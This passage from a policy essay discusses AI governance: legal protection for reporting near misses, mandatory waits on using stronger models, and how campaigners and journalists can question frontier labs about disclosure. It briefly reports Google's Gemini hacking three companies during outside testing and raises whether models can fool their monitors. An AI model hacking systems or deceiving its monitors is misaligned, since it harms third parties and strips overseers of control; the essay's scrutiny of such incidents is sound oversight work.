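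The aviation and environmental schemes protect people who admit specific mistakes, except when the harm is serious. The Illinois bill would have protected developers who produced general documents, and only when the harm was enormous. Critics of the bill can therefore still support protection for companies that report near misses.

### Rules on pace

None of these remedies would help a careful company that slows down because of what it finds while its rivals carry on. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both are forms of what Carlsmith calls collective restraint.

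Suppose a careful company finishes such a model 90 days before its rival. If the careful company alone waits 75 days before using it, its lead shrinks to 15 days. If backlash produces a rule that makes the rival also wait 75 days once it has a similar model, the rival can't start using its own until day 165, and the careful company keeps its 90-day lead despite the delay.

A rule like this works only if the government can tell when a company has reached the relevant level of capability. A secretive startup might say that its model was below that level. Inspectors would have to check, which is why Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day verify commitments on pace.

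Equal rules are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, because a developer can't impose a wait on people who have already downloaded the weights, or report incidents it never hears about. Open weights do help scrutiny in one way, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the developer's permission, so the developer can't easily hide a fault in the model itself. But how people use their private copies remains hidden.

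### What campaigners and journalists can do without new laws

Campaigners can begin by asking every company the same questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) provides a useful list of what to ask about the models that laboratories use internally. How long do the models work without human supervision? How many changes to the process for training new models does a human expert review? Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? Companies could publish short answers and give sensitive details to regulators. According to the paper, this can't entirely remove the risk to a company's reputation.

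The Future of Life Institute already surveys companies, and *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI's answer on how it responds to incidents. But the institute's 2026 index advised only OpenAI to change the timing of its testing, because only OpenAI had disclosed its practice. The institute could have asked the other companies when they do their testing and listed those that did not answer.

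When a company does not answer their questions, journalists can write "did not answer" next to its name instead of leaving it out of the story. They should keep this separate from any judgement about safety, because a small startup may have nothing to report, and a secretive company with good safeguards would otherwise look reckless.

Asking companies questions can also reveal facts they have not volunteered. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Anyone relying on the companies' own announcements that autumn would have thought only OpenAI and Anthropic had this problem.

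When companies publish incidents, reporters should ask how thoroughly they checked for them. Suppose one company checks all its agents' activity and reports 20 incidents, while another checks a tenth and reports four. If the unchecked activity is similar, the second company has had about 40. A headline comparing 20 with four would make the first company look worse for checking more.

Campaigners can also criticise a company for delaying a report rather than for making one. OpenAI deserved criticism for taking a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but if campaigners gave it no credit for reporting the breach, the next company would learn to wait longer. Campaigners could also ask every frontier company for the same commitment, as Michaël Trazzi did when he asked several laboratories to agree to a conditional pause, and then name the companies that refuse.
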